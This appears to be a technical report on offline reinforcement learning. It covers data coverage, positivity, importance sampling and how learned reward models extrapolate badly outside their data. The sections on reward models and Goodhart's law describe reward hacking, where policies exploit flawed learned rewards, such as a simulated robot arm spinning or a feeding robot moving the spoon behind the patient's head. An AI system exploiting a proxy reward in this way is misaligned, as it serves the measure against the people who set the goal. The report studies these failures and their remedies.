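# Data coverage, positivity and reward extrapolation in offline reinforcement learning

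## Learning a policy from fixed data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions over time to collect as much reward as possible. Usually, a program acts, observes the result and adjusts. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the offline version as learning from a static set of records, with no chance to collect more. Its appeal is clearest where trial and error would harm people. A hospital, for example, may have years of records of its physicians' decisions and the outcomes, but it would not let a half-trained program experiment on patients. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, add recommendation systems and online education as other applications. In all these cases, people are part of the environment, and accurate simulators of people are hard to build.

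A decision rule can improve on the physicians only by sometimes making different decisions, but the records may contain little or no information about the consequences of those decisions. Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as fundamentally about answering "what if" questions.

### States, actions and returns

Records of patients treated for high blood pressure are an example of fixed data. At each visit, the physician sees a state s, which consists of the patient's current reading, age, other drugs and past results. The physician picks an action a, such as one of several drugs. A reward r scores the outcome, for instance 1 if the next reading falls in the target range and 0 if it does not. The patient returns in a new state s′, and the transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible new state. A state and an action taken in it form a state-action pair,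 written (s, a).

A Markov decision process is the standard formal model of such a problem. It consists of states, actions, rewards, transitions, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Its main assumption is that once the current state and action are known, the past adds no information about the reward or the next state. Medical charts may not satisfy this assumption because they leave out much relevant information. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that treating the whole history as the state always restores the assumption, though that state may be too large to work with.

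A policy π gives, for each state, a probability π(a | s) for each action. The measure of a policy is its expected discounted return:

J(π) = E_π[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here E_π is the average over courses of treatment in which every choice follows π. As Gazi and colleagues explain, the discount γ can be read as the probability that the process continues after each step. With γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), or ten visits.

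The value function Q^π(s, a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. It satisfies a recursive equation, the Bellman equation:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ Q^π(s′, a′) ]

The next state s′ comes from P and the next action a′ from π. Many methods estimate Q because it reduces a long-run problem to a separate choice in each state. Anyone who knew the physicians' Q exactly could pick the highest-valued action in each state and do at least as well as the physicians.

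Occupancy is how often a policy visits each pair, with later visits discounted:

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr_π(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

These numbers sum to one, and J(π) equals the average reward under d^π divided by (1 − γ). So two policies in the same environment differ in return only because they visit state-action pairs with different frequencies. The central comparison in offline reinforcement learning is therefore between the pairs a policy visits and the pairs in the data.

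The behaviour policy, π_D, is the policy that produced the records, here the physicians' habits. The target policy is the one being evaluated or constructed. Each record is a tuple (s, a, r, s′), and d^D is the distribution from which the records' state-action pairs are drawn. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, distinguishes datasets of whole trajectories, such as hospital records, from datasets of independently drawn pairs. Theorists often assume independent pairs because the statistics are simpler.

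Regret is the shortfall of the learned policy π̂ against the best policy, or some other comparison policy, π⋆:

regret = J(π⋆) − J(π̂)

Both terms are true returns, which cannot be read directly from the dataset. In online reinforcement learning, "regret" usually means the shortfall summed over the whole learning period. An offline learner deploys no policy until training ends, so its regret depends only on the final policy.

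### One decision instead of many

Suppose each patient comes once and receives one drug. The decision process then has a single step and is called a contextual bandit. The action affects no later states or rewards, so there are no transitions to model, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward for giving drug a to a patient in state s.

Researchers usually apply this setup to language models by treating the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes its training environment as a bandit that presents a random customer prompt, takes a response, returns a reward and ends the episode. The reward comes from a reward model, which is a function fitted to data to predict how good a response is.

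*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes both the one-step view, which treats a whole response as a single action, and a finer-grained view, which treats each partial response as a state and each next token (a word or piece of a word) as an action. In the finer-grained view, the next state is just the old text with the token appended, as *SeeUPO* (2026) notes for single-turn tasks, so there are no unknown transitions to estimate. The reward also usually arrives only when the response is complete, so the one-step view loses little. However, it makes the set of actions enormous, and any dataset contains only a tiny fraction of them. The one-step view fits less well when a user or a software tool replies and the model must answer again, because those replies are real transitions. *SeeUPO* models such tasks as full decision processes.

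### What trial and error corrects

Suppose an algorithm overrates a drug for patients with kidney disease. An online learner prescribes the drug, sees poor results, and lowers its estimate. Underrating is harder to correct because the learner avoids actions it rates low, so online methods deliberately try some actions that seem inferior. An offline learner can't test any actions, so the overrated drug keeps its estimate and the final policy prescribes it. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) coined the term "extrapolation error" for unrealistic value estimates of state-action pairs that are unlikely in the dataset or missing from it. They observed that such errors can even help an online learner by prompting useful exploration.

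Their experiment shows how much the correction matters. They trained two agents simultaneously on a simulated hopping robot, using the same algorithm and the same stream of data. Only one agent controlled the robot, and the other performed far worse in every trial.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the comparison on 57 Atari video games. The active and passive agents trained on identical batches in identical order and differed only in their random initial weights, yet the passive agent generally failed to learn from data that worked for the active one. Halfway through training, after 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, on average. In a second version, the team copied a trained agent, froze the original, and trained the copy further on games the original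 played. The copy started out near-optimal and its data came from the same policy it started with, but its play still got worse quickly in all but the easiest games. These experiments used neural networks in simulators, and hospital data differ in many ways, but the second result is hard to explain without the missing feedback. Variety in the data also matters, since the passive agent's performance came closer to the active one's when the active one took more random actions.

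A policy trained to copy an expert can make many mistakes even if every decision in its data is correct. Levine and colleagues work through a known result for a policy that chooses wrongly in a fraction ε of the states in the data, over a course of H decisions. If the policy is trained only on the expert's states, its number of mistakes can grow as H²ε, because one wrong choice can carry it into states the expert never entered, where its low error rate no longer holds and further mistakes follow. If the learner may act and then ask the expert for the right action in the states it reaches, the number grows only as Hε. For a hundred decisions and an error rate of one percent, H²ε is 100 and Hε is 1.

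### Three functions that can be wrong

An offline learner may fit a reward function, a transition function, a value function, or some combination of these. In Gazi and colleagues' terms, model-based methods estimate rewards and transitions and then plan with them. Many model-free methods estimate values directly. Each of the three functions can fit the data well and be inaccurate elsewhere, but the errors affect different predictions, namely the immediate reward, the next state, or the expected return.

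Let r̂ and P̂ be the fitted reward and transitions, and Q̂ the value computed from them for some fixed policy. Write V(s) for the average of Q over the policy's actions in s, and V̂ for its estimate. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

Q̂(s, a) − Q(s, a) = [ r̂(s, a) − r(s, a) ] + γ[ E_P̂ V̂(s′) − E_P V̂(s′) ] + γ E_P[ V̂(s′) − V(s′) ]

The first bracket is reward error, as when the fitted function overstates how well a drug lowers the next reading. The second is transition error. For example, the drug lowers the reading but also harms the kidneys, and the fitted model fails to predict that the patient will return in a worse state. The effect of this error depends on how much the possible next states differ in value. The last term is existing error in the next state's value, which carries over to the current state's value. Fujimoto and colleagues derive an equation of the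 same form for small problems in which the transition estimates are simple counts.

A value function fitted directly combines all of this into one number, so we cannot tell from a bad estimate what caused the error. It is also specific to one policy. For example, the long-run value of prescribing a drug today depends on who handles the later visits, even though the drug's effect is the same whoever prescribes it. In a bandit, only the first bracket remains, so for a language model under the one-step view, extrapolation involves only the reward model.

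Learned models of an environment's transitions also benefit from trial and error. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) applies the active-and-passive design to agents that learn such models. The active agent uses its own experience to adapt its model, which the paper describes as a self-correction mechanism.

### Recorded rewards and learned rewards

Sometimes the reward is a known formula. If it is 1 whenever the next reading is in range, for example, the learner can compute it from the next state, and only the transitions are uncertain. Often the records contain a reward for each action taken but no formula, so the learner has to estimate the rewards other actions would have produced. In other cases, the outcome of interest comes too late to score individual decisions. Gazi and colleagues give the example of heart health after six months, for which researchers build substitute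 rewards from earlier measurements.

A log of chatbot conversations typically has no reward at all. It contains prompts and responses, and the quality of a response has to come from people. They can give scores, but it is more common to show them two responses to one prompt and ask which is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual statistical link between such choices and a hidden reward, the Bradley-Terry model:

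P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the prompt and y₁ and y₂ are the responses. If the two rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. The response with the higher reward has about a 73% chance if the rewards differ by one, and about 88% if they differ by two. Fitting the reward model means choosing the function r that makes the recorded choices most probable. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the probabilities, and the zero point is arbitrary. The InstructGPT team set it so that the demonstrations written by their labellers had an average reward of zero.

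That team asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons. Most of the responses came from models trained to imitate human-written answers, so those models served as the behaviour policy. In the next stage of training, the language model produces new responses and receives a reward for each, as in online learning. But the learner is still offline with respect to human judgement, because the rewards come from the fitted model and no person judges the new responses. The InstructGPT paper notes that one can collect new comparisons on the current best policy and repeat the process. Doing so restores some of the correction that online learning provides.

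### Rare pairs and absent pairs

The support of the data distribution is the set of state-action pairs with probability above zero. Suppose the records contain 1,000 visits by patients in the same state, and physicians gave drug A 990 times, drug B ten times and drug C never. If A and B each worked half the time, the standard error of the estimated success rate is about 1.6 percentage points for A and 16 for B. We can't calculate a success rate or standard error for C from these visits, so any estimate of its effect comes from assumptions about how C resembles the other drugs, or how these patients resemble others who did receive it.

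More records of the same kind will make the estimate for B more precise. They will help with C only if physicians sometimes prescribe it in that state, say once in 5,000 visits, in which case C is inside the support and is missing from the data by chance. An analyst cannot tell from 1,000 visits whether physicians prescribe C rarely or never, and needs outside knowledge, such as a prescribing rule, to decide.

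In practice, unobserved and rarely observed pairs are hard to separate for two reasons. First, neural networks tend to fit thinly represented parts of their data badly, so Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, extend their warning about unobserved pairs to rarely observed ones. Ostrovski and colleagues argue that these errors can persist however much data the same source supplies. Second, when states are detailed, almost no exact state occurs twice, so nearly every pair the new policy meets is absent from the data. It then matters whether the data contain enough similar pairs, and similarity depends on the function being fitted. Theorists address absent pairs with positivity, the assumption that the behaviour policy gives some probability to every action the target policy might take, and rare pairs with coverage coefficients, which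 measure how thinly the data represent what a policy visits.

### From batch to offline

Offline reinforcement learning was earlier called batch reinforcement learning. Gulcehre and colleagues trace it to least-squares methods for estimating values, from the 1990s, and to fitted Q iteration, from 2005, which learns a value function through a sequence of ordinary regressions. Levine and colleagues preferred "offline" because "batch" can also mean a chunk of data in a process that keeps collecting more. By then deep neural networks had changed what people hoped to do with large stores of old data, and Fujimoto and colleagues had shown that standard deep algorithms could do much worse than the policy that gathered the data. They addressed this by restricting the learner to actions resembling those in the data. In 2021 Gulcehre and colleagues sorted recent methods into three groups. Some keep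 the policy close to the behaviour policy, some lower the estimated value of state-action pairs missing from the data, and some learn a model of the environment and lower the rewards it predicts for such pairs. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) still presents the first two as the common strategy. Preference training for language models commonly uses a version of the first, penalizing the model for drifting from its starting point, as Liu and colleagues describe.

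## How a reward model goes wrong outside its data

A reward model that fits its data closely can still produce a bad policy. The one-step problem is the simplest setting that shows this, one where only the reward estimate can be wrong.

With one step, J(π) is simply a policy's average true reward. Write Ĵ(π) for its average fitted reward. The best policy π⋆ maximises J, and the learned policy π̂ maximises Ĵ. Adding and subtracting the fitted averages splits the regret into three parts:

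J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = [ J(π⋆) − Ĵ(π⋆) ] + [ Ĵ(π⋆) − Ĵ(π̂) ] + [ Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) ]

The middle bracket is never positive, because no policy has a higher fitted reward than π̂. The first bracket is the amount by which the model underrates the best policy, and the last is the amount by which it overrates the learned one. Neither can exceed the corresponding average of absolute errors, so

regret ≤ E_π⋆ |r̂ − r| + E_π̂ |r̂ − r|

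Training lowers the error averaged over the data distribution d^D, but neither term in the bound is an average over d^D. The second term is more worrying because it covers actions that the optimiser picked for their high predicted reward. The same argument works for many steps with known transitions, except that the averages are over occupancies and the whole bound is divided by 1 − γ.

### A small error on the data and a large regret

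In an example with one state and two actions, action a makes up 99.9% of the data, and its true and learned rewards are both 0.5. Action b makes up the other 0.1%, with a true reward of 0 and a learned reward of 1. The mean absolute error on the data is only 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. But the optimiser picks b because its learned reward is higher, and earns 0 instead of the 0.5 from a. The three brackets in the decomposition are 0, −0.5 and 1, which sum to a regret of 0.5.

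If b's share of the data falls to one in 100,000, the mean error falls to 0.00001, but the regret is still 0.5. So a low mean error, however small, doesn't guarantee low regret unless there is a limit on the ratio between how often the learned policy takes an action and how often that action appears in the data. This ratio is 1,000 in the original example, and coverage coefficients are built from such ratios.

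The problem is worse with a finite sample, which may contain no b. For 1,000 records, the probability of this is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and every possible reward for b then fits the records equally well. A separate test set of 1,000 records is just as likely to miss b, and there is about a 14% chance that both sets miss it.

### Selecting overestimates

The example assumed that the model overrates b. When there are many options, choosing the one with the highest estimate tends to pick an overrated one, even if the estimates are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis. If three drugs all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 drugs it averages about 2.0, and with 1,000 about 3.2.

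There is a short proof of how fast this grows. For N Gaussian errors X₁, …, X_N with mean zero and standard deviation at most σ, and for any δ > 0,

E[max Xᵢ] ≤ (1/δ) log Σᵢ E[exp(δXᵢ)] ≤ (log N)/δ + σ²δ/2

The first step uses Jensen's inequality and the fact that the largest exponential is one term of the sum. The second uses the formula for the mean of the exponential of a Gaussian. Setting δ = √(2 log N)/σ gives a bound of σ√(2 log N). *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) includes this proof and a lower bound of the same order for independent errors. The bias therefore grows without limit as N increases, but slowly. Going from a thousand options to a million raises it from about 3.2σ to 4.9σ. It is also proportional to σ, so rarely observed actions contribute the most to it.

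Suppose a dataset has 990 records of a standard drug that works 60% of the time, and ten records for each of twenty rare drugs that each work half the time. The standard drug's estimated success rate will be close to 60%. The highest estimate among the rare drugs will average about 79%, and in about 98% of samples at least one rare drug will have an estimate of 70% or more. A learner that trusts these estimates will nearly always choose a rare drug over the standard one, even though the standard drug is better.

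Disappointment can occur without regret, however. If all the drugs are equally good, the forecast is wrong but the choice does no harm. In a correction to their simulated figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) still found that expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

Assuming Gaussian errors is also fairly optimistic, because very large Gaussian errors are so rare. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how selecting harder on the estimate eventually stops improving the true objective when the errors have heavier tails relative to it. If the tails are heavy enough, selecting harder makes the true objective worse.

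More data of the same kind reduces σ, but it may not stop a model from overestimating the value of the decisions chosen with it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example. As the sample grows, the mean squared error goes to zero and the fitted model stops varying from sample to sample, yet the predicted value of the chosen decisions still exceeds their actual value by more than a fixed positive amount. Splitting or resampling the data reproduces the same bias, so neither check would reveal it. This error is systematic, as are many of the errors a reward model makes where it has no data.

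### What fills the gap

A fitted reward function returns a number for every state-action pair, including pairs unlike its data. For those pairs, the number comes from the function class and the training procedure. For example, a linear model extends its fitted line, while a neural network's output depends on its architecture, random initial weights and when training stopped.

Suppose a robot is learning to feed a patient from recorded attempts. Let d be the spoon's position in centimetres relative to the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it, and let the true reward be −|d|. If every recorded attempt approaches from the front, a reward model that learns −d fits the data perfectly. But at 30 centimetres behind the mouth, the true reward is −30 and the fitted reward is +30, so optimising the fitted reward moves the spoon behind the patient's head.

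In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found this error in a simulated feeding task. "Causal confusion" means that a model relies on something that merely correlates with the reward in its data. They describe their study as the first systematic one of this problem in rewards learned from preferences. They produced attempts of varying quality by adding random actions to an expert policy, and labelled pairs of attempts using the true reward. Then they fitted a network to 52,326 comparisons and trained a policy on its output for a million steps. For comparison, they trained a second policy on the true reward. In the last three columns below, the first number is for the policy trained on the learned reward and the second is for the one trained on the true reward.

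| Task | Test accuracy | Return under learned reward | Return under true reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The learned reward scores the failing policy above the competent one in every task. Optimisation therefore worked, and the fault lies in the reward.

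In the reaching task, the robot arm folded up and spun. The learned reward had correctly rated folded arms below successful reaches in the test data. But joint speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the network gave it a small positive weight. Spinning raised joint speed so far beyond its usual range that this term dominated the total reward. Removing inputs that had no effect on the true reward improved performance drastically. This didn't help in the feeding task, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which a correct reward also needs.

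Test accuracy was a poor guide to policy quality. In experiments with noisy labels, some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5%. Tien and colleagues also measured how far each learned reward was from the true one. Compared with rewards learned from clean labels, those learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward on the pairs used to fit them, but further from it on the pairs the trained policy visited. I know of no more direct illustration of why the regret bound contains no average over the data.

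Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, set up a cleaner test in which a simulated robot has to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always has the same colour during training. A standard reward model for the picking task ranked 98% of new pairs correctly, but only 54% once the researchers swapped the colours. When the model worked from images, its accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, well below chance, as expected if it were following colour. The drop in accuracy varied a lot, and in one pushing task it was only from 100% to 98.7%.

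Adding comparisons of the same kind, from 200 up to 2,000 per task, hardly helped the standard approach. Giving a reason with each choice ("the cube is larger") helped more. The method trains the model to account for each preference using only the part of its internal representation that aligns with the stated reason. With 1,000 comparisons in each of two tasks, this raised accuracy on the picking task with swapped colours to 82%. The reasons supply information that the comparisons lack, although a program generated both in this experiment.

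### Rewards that cannot train a new policy

Many preference-learning systems keep collecting comparisons on the current policy's behaviour. These new comparisons correct errors as the policy runs into them, so the final policy may behave well even if the final reward model is poor. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested the reward model separately by freezing it and training a policy on it from scratch.

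In one of their tasks, HalfCheetah, a simulated robot learns to run. In each run of the experiment, the team collected 2,000 comparisons while the original policy trained, and they varied the length of that training from one million to eight million steps. At each setting they learned ten reward models and trained five new policies on each. Longer training improved the original policy but made the new policies worse. With eight million steps, most of the compared behaviour was good, so the data contained few examples of the transition from bad running to good. The researchers suspect that the reward model therefore gave poor guidance to policies that were just starting to learn. The poorly covered region in this case was incompetent behaviour, which every new policy has to pass through. They found no such trend in a small grid world.

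In a larger grid of 20 by 20 cells, the true reward favoured staying in one half, so the original policy rarely visited the other half. With little or no data there, single networks sometimes gave those cells spuriously high rewards. Some new policies trained with single networks did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the team averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original.

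The Gaussian case suggests why. If five networks make independent errors on an unvisited cell, the error of their average has 45% of the standard deviation of a single network's error, and the expected size of the largest error shrinks by the same factor. Averaging would not remove an error that all five networks share, such as using signed distance for the spoon.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes a control condition that freezes a reward model after initial training and keeps optimising the policy against it. In the worst random seed of the robot-control tasks, predicted return rose far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed. The other seeds did not show this, and the average effect was small and not significant. The frozen model worked where the early data were enough to capture the true reward.

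*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents a method for correcting a reward function written by a person. The method learns the correction by comparing runs of the policy that the reward produces with runs of a reference policy. Where the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, the method favours lowering the worse run's score over raising the better run's, because optimising a reward steers the policy towards overrated behaviour. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method consistently matched or outperformed the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed substantially fewer comparisons to produce good policies.

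### The geometry of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested for this effect in small decision processes, including grids, trees and randomly generated ones. They drew pairs of random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two to make proxies at various distances from it. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true return rose and then fell. Because the proxies were random mixtures, this figure does not estimate how often rewards fitted to data fail.

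In their explanation, the occupancies of all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and a policy's return measures how far its occupancy lies in that direction. If the proxy and the true reward are less than 90° apart, an optimiser that starts inside the polytope and moves in the proxy's direction will at first increase both returns. When it reaches a face, it has to move along that face, and its new direction may be more than 90° from the true reward, in which case the true return falls.

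An example with three drugs shows how optimizing a learned reward can first raise the true return and then lower it. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 0, and the learned rewards are 0, 0.75 and 1. Subtracting each reward function's average doesn't change how it ranks policies, and the angle between the two functions is then about 74°. The starting policy prescribes each drug a third of the time, for a true return of 0.33. Following the steepest increase in learned reward reduces A's share to zero and raises B's to 3/7 and C's to 4/7, which raises the true return to 0.43. After that, the learned reward can increase only by replacing B with C, which lowers the true return to zero.

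Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. Suppose the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. A step at an angle φ to the proxy is safe for every such reward if φ + θ is below 90°, or equivalently if cos φ > sin θ. The optimiser can compute cos φ by dividing the proxy gain per unit of distance moved by the largest possible gain per unit of distance, and it should stop as soon as this ratio drops below sin θ. In the drug example, sin θ is 0.96. The ratio is 1 on the first stretch and 0.24 on the second, so the rule stops at the corner and keeps the return of 0.43.

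Always prescribing B would have earned 1, so safety reduces the reward here. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true return but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment.

It also needs a valid θ, which accuracy on the data does not provide. In the example with actions a and b, the two rewards rank the actions in opposite order, so the angle between them is 180° even though the mean error is 0.001. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the learning algorithm and the amount of data, or from expert judgement. An estimate based on the algorithm and the amount of data would also have to account for which actions the data cover.

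*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a related definition, in which the proxy correlates with the true reward on the state-action pairs that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking then means that the optimised policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The paper builds on an earlier remedy that keeps the learned policy's occupancy close to the reference policy's, especially when the correlation is weak.

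### Errors that do no harm

A reward model can be badly wrong and still lead to the best policy. If the learned reward of action b were −10, the error would be ten times larger than before, but the regret would be zero. The errors matter only if they change the ranking of policies that the optimiser can reach. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the angle between two reward functions is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order.

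In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), Michaud, Gleave and Russell learned a reward in a small grid world that differed substantially from the true one, yet policies trained on the two had almost identical returns. The agreement was partly luck, and in a changed environment the same learned reward would have produced a policy with a true return of zero. This report later covers a much more extreme case, offline learning from deliberately wrong rewards.

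The policies an optimiser reaches also depend on where it starts and how it updates. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy gradient, the usual method for training language models on a reward, which shifts probability towards outputs that score above the current average. They prove that errors on outputs with very low starting probability have almost no effect over a given length of training. Errors on outputs that score below the starting average are usually harmless too. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can even help when that answer is likely at the start, because it can keep the policy from getting stuck on it.

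This is a real objection to any argument that treats the optimiser as a perfect maximiser, but it weakens as training gets longer. The guarantee holds only if b's starting probability is below a threshold, and that threshold shrinks exponentially with training time. In the simplest version of the setting, with learned rewards of 0.5 and 1, b's probability p grows at the rate p²(1 − p)². It takes about 1,013 units of training time to reach one half from 0.1%, and about 13 from 10%. By contrast, a procedure that scores both actions and takes the higher-scoring one picks b immediately.

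## Positivity and which policies the data can evaluate

The failures above came from the values that fitted reward functions return for actions outside the data. An analyst can avoid fitting a reward function by estimating a new policy's return from the recorded rewards alone, giving a record more weight if the new policy is more likely to take its action. This works only if the behaviour policy has some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take. This condition, called positivity, determines which policies an analyst can evaluate from a dataset without further assumptions about rewards.

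### Three strengths of positivity

The propensity of an action is π_D(a | s), the probability that the behaviour policy takes it in state s. The weakest useful version of positivity concerns a single target policy π and requires the propensity to be above zero wherever π(a | s) is. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, give the example of penicillin, which hospitals avoid giving to patients with a penicillin allergy. Hospital records can't show what would happen if every patient received penicillin, but researchers can still use them to evaluate a plan that excludes allergic patients.

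Searching over many policies usually requires full support, meaning that the logging policy gives every action a propensity above zero in every state. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) point out in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that a search over the usual neural-network policies needs full support, because these policies give every action at least a tiny probability. They consider this requirement unreasonable for many real systems, such as a recommender that shows only a small part of a large film catalogue.

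Strict positivity requires every propensity to exceed some fixed number η > 0. Suppose physicians prescribe drug B less and less as kidney function worsens, with a propensity that approaches zero but never reaches it. Then B has support in every state, but no fixed η > 0 is below all of its propensities. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) explain in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* that support for all actions is enough to determine an average treatment effect from unlimited data, but that without assumptions about the outcomes, only strict positivity can guarantee that the error shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n. This is because the best achievable variance contains the outcome's variance divided by the propensity, so a patient with a propensity of 0.001 contributes 500 times as much to it as one with a propensity of 0.5 and the same outcome variance.

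Positivity is paired with the assumption of no unmeasured confounding, which means that among patients with the same recorded state, the physicians' choice of drug is unrelated to how well each drug would work. If physicians gave B mainly to frail patients and the charts didn't record frailty, B would look worse than it is, no matter how often they prescribed it.

The two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Recording more about each patient makes hidden confounding less likely, but it also makes the physician's choice easier to predict, which pushes some propensities towards zero. With two treatments and η = 0.1, D'Amour and colleagues' result implies that no classifier can predict the treatment from the patient's records with more than 90% accuracy. They also show that as the number of recorded variables grows, the treated and untreated groups must have nearly equal averages on most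 of them, unless the variables are highly correlated. This is a strong requirement, because physicians often choose treatments based on how patients differ.

### Reweighting recorded rewards

In the one-step problem, with r(s, a) as the mean reward, the return of the target policy is

J(π) = E_s Σₐ π(a | s) r(s, a)

= E_s Σₐ π_D(a | s) · [ π(a | s) / π_D(a | s) ] · r(s, a)

= E_{π_D}[ w r ], where w = π(a | s) / π_D(a | s)

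The second line multiplies and divides by the propensity, and this is where positivity enters, since nobody can divide by zero. Actions that the target policy never takes contribute nothing to the first line, so the proof needs only the weakest version. The third line is an average over the behaviour policy's own decisions, which the records estimate directly:

Ĵ(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ

This is the importance-sampling estimator, also known as inverse propensity scoring. Suppose physicians give drug A 80% of the time and drug B 20%, with success rates of 60% and 40%, and the target policy would give each drug half the time. Records of A get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and records of B get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The expected estimate is 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, which is the target policy's true success rate.

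An unbiased estimator is right on average over many datasets, but its estimate from any one dataset may be poor. For example, if physicians gave B once in a hundred visits and the target policy always gives it, each record of B has a weight of 100 and the other 99% have a weight of zero.

### What the estimate leaves out

When support is missing, the sum over recorded actions skips the unsupported ones. Sachdeva and colleagues give the resulting bias:

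E[Ĵ(π)] − J(π) = − E_s Σ π(a | s) r(s, a), summing over actions with π_D(a | s) = 0

Suppose the data contain only action a, with a mean reward of 0.6, and the target policy takes a half the time and action b the other half. If b's mean reward is 0.8, the target policy's true return is 0.7. Every record has an importance weight of 0.5, so the expected estimate is 0.3. The estimate omits b's contribution to the return, which is half of b's mean reward, or 0.4.

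The estimator therefore treats unsupported actions as if they earned zero. This discourages the learner from choosing them if rewards run from 0 to 1, but if rewards run from −1 to 0, zero is the best possible value. Suppose a good policy uses only supported actions and earns −0.1. A bad policy takes unsupported actions worth −1 in 70% of cases and supported actions worth 0 in the rest. The bad policy's true return is −0.7, but its expected estimate is 0, so a learner that maximises the estimate prefers it.

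Sachdeva and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They define support divergence as the probability that a policy takes an unsupported action. For some reward distributions, even with unlimited data, maximising the importance-sampling estimate can lose at least the full range of rewards times the largest support divergence among the candidate policies, so a single candidate with high divergence can make the loss large. In their experiments, shifting all rewards from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0 made plain importance sampling perform much worse, although the shift doesn't change which policy is best.

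### Why more records do not help

Suppose two hospitals differ only in how well b works: it always succeeds in one and never in the other. If physicians at both hospitals prescribe only a, the two sets of records have exactly the same distribution. The target policy that takes b half the time earns 0.8 in one hospital and 0.3 in the other, so any estimate from the records is wrong by at least 0.25 for one of them. This holds for every estimator, no matter how many records it uses. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) proves a general form of this argument and shows that avoiding the problem requires either an assumption that links unsupported actions to supported ones or new data in which someone takes the missing action. Jiang and Xie note that operators of one-step systems often add a little uniform exploration to their logging to collect such data.

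More records do help when an action is missing by chance, as drug C might be in the earlier example. Zivich and colleagues call such a chance absence a failure of stochastic positivity, which concerns the proportions in a sample. They distinguish this from deterministic positivity, which concerns the true propensities.

But if the state includes a continuous variable such as exact age or weight, the analyst also needs a model to pool similar patients, and the form of that model is a further assumption. Flexible methods also require this kind of assumption. Zivich and colleagues give an example dataset in which all 15 people in one subgroup took the treatment. They estimated the propensities with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Requiring at least ten people in each final group gave sensible values, but lowering the minimum to five could produce an estimated propensity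 of zero and therefore a division by zero.

### Weights over many steps

For a course of H decisions, the probability of a whole trajectory is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio, and the weight of a trajectory is

w(τ) = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_D(aₜ | sₜ)

Multiplying this weight by the trajectory's discounted return and averaging over trajectories gives an unbiased estimate of J(π) if positivity holds at every step. The analyst doesn't need to know how states change, which is an advantage over fitting a transition model, but the weights multiply across steps.

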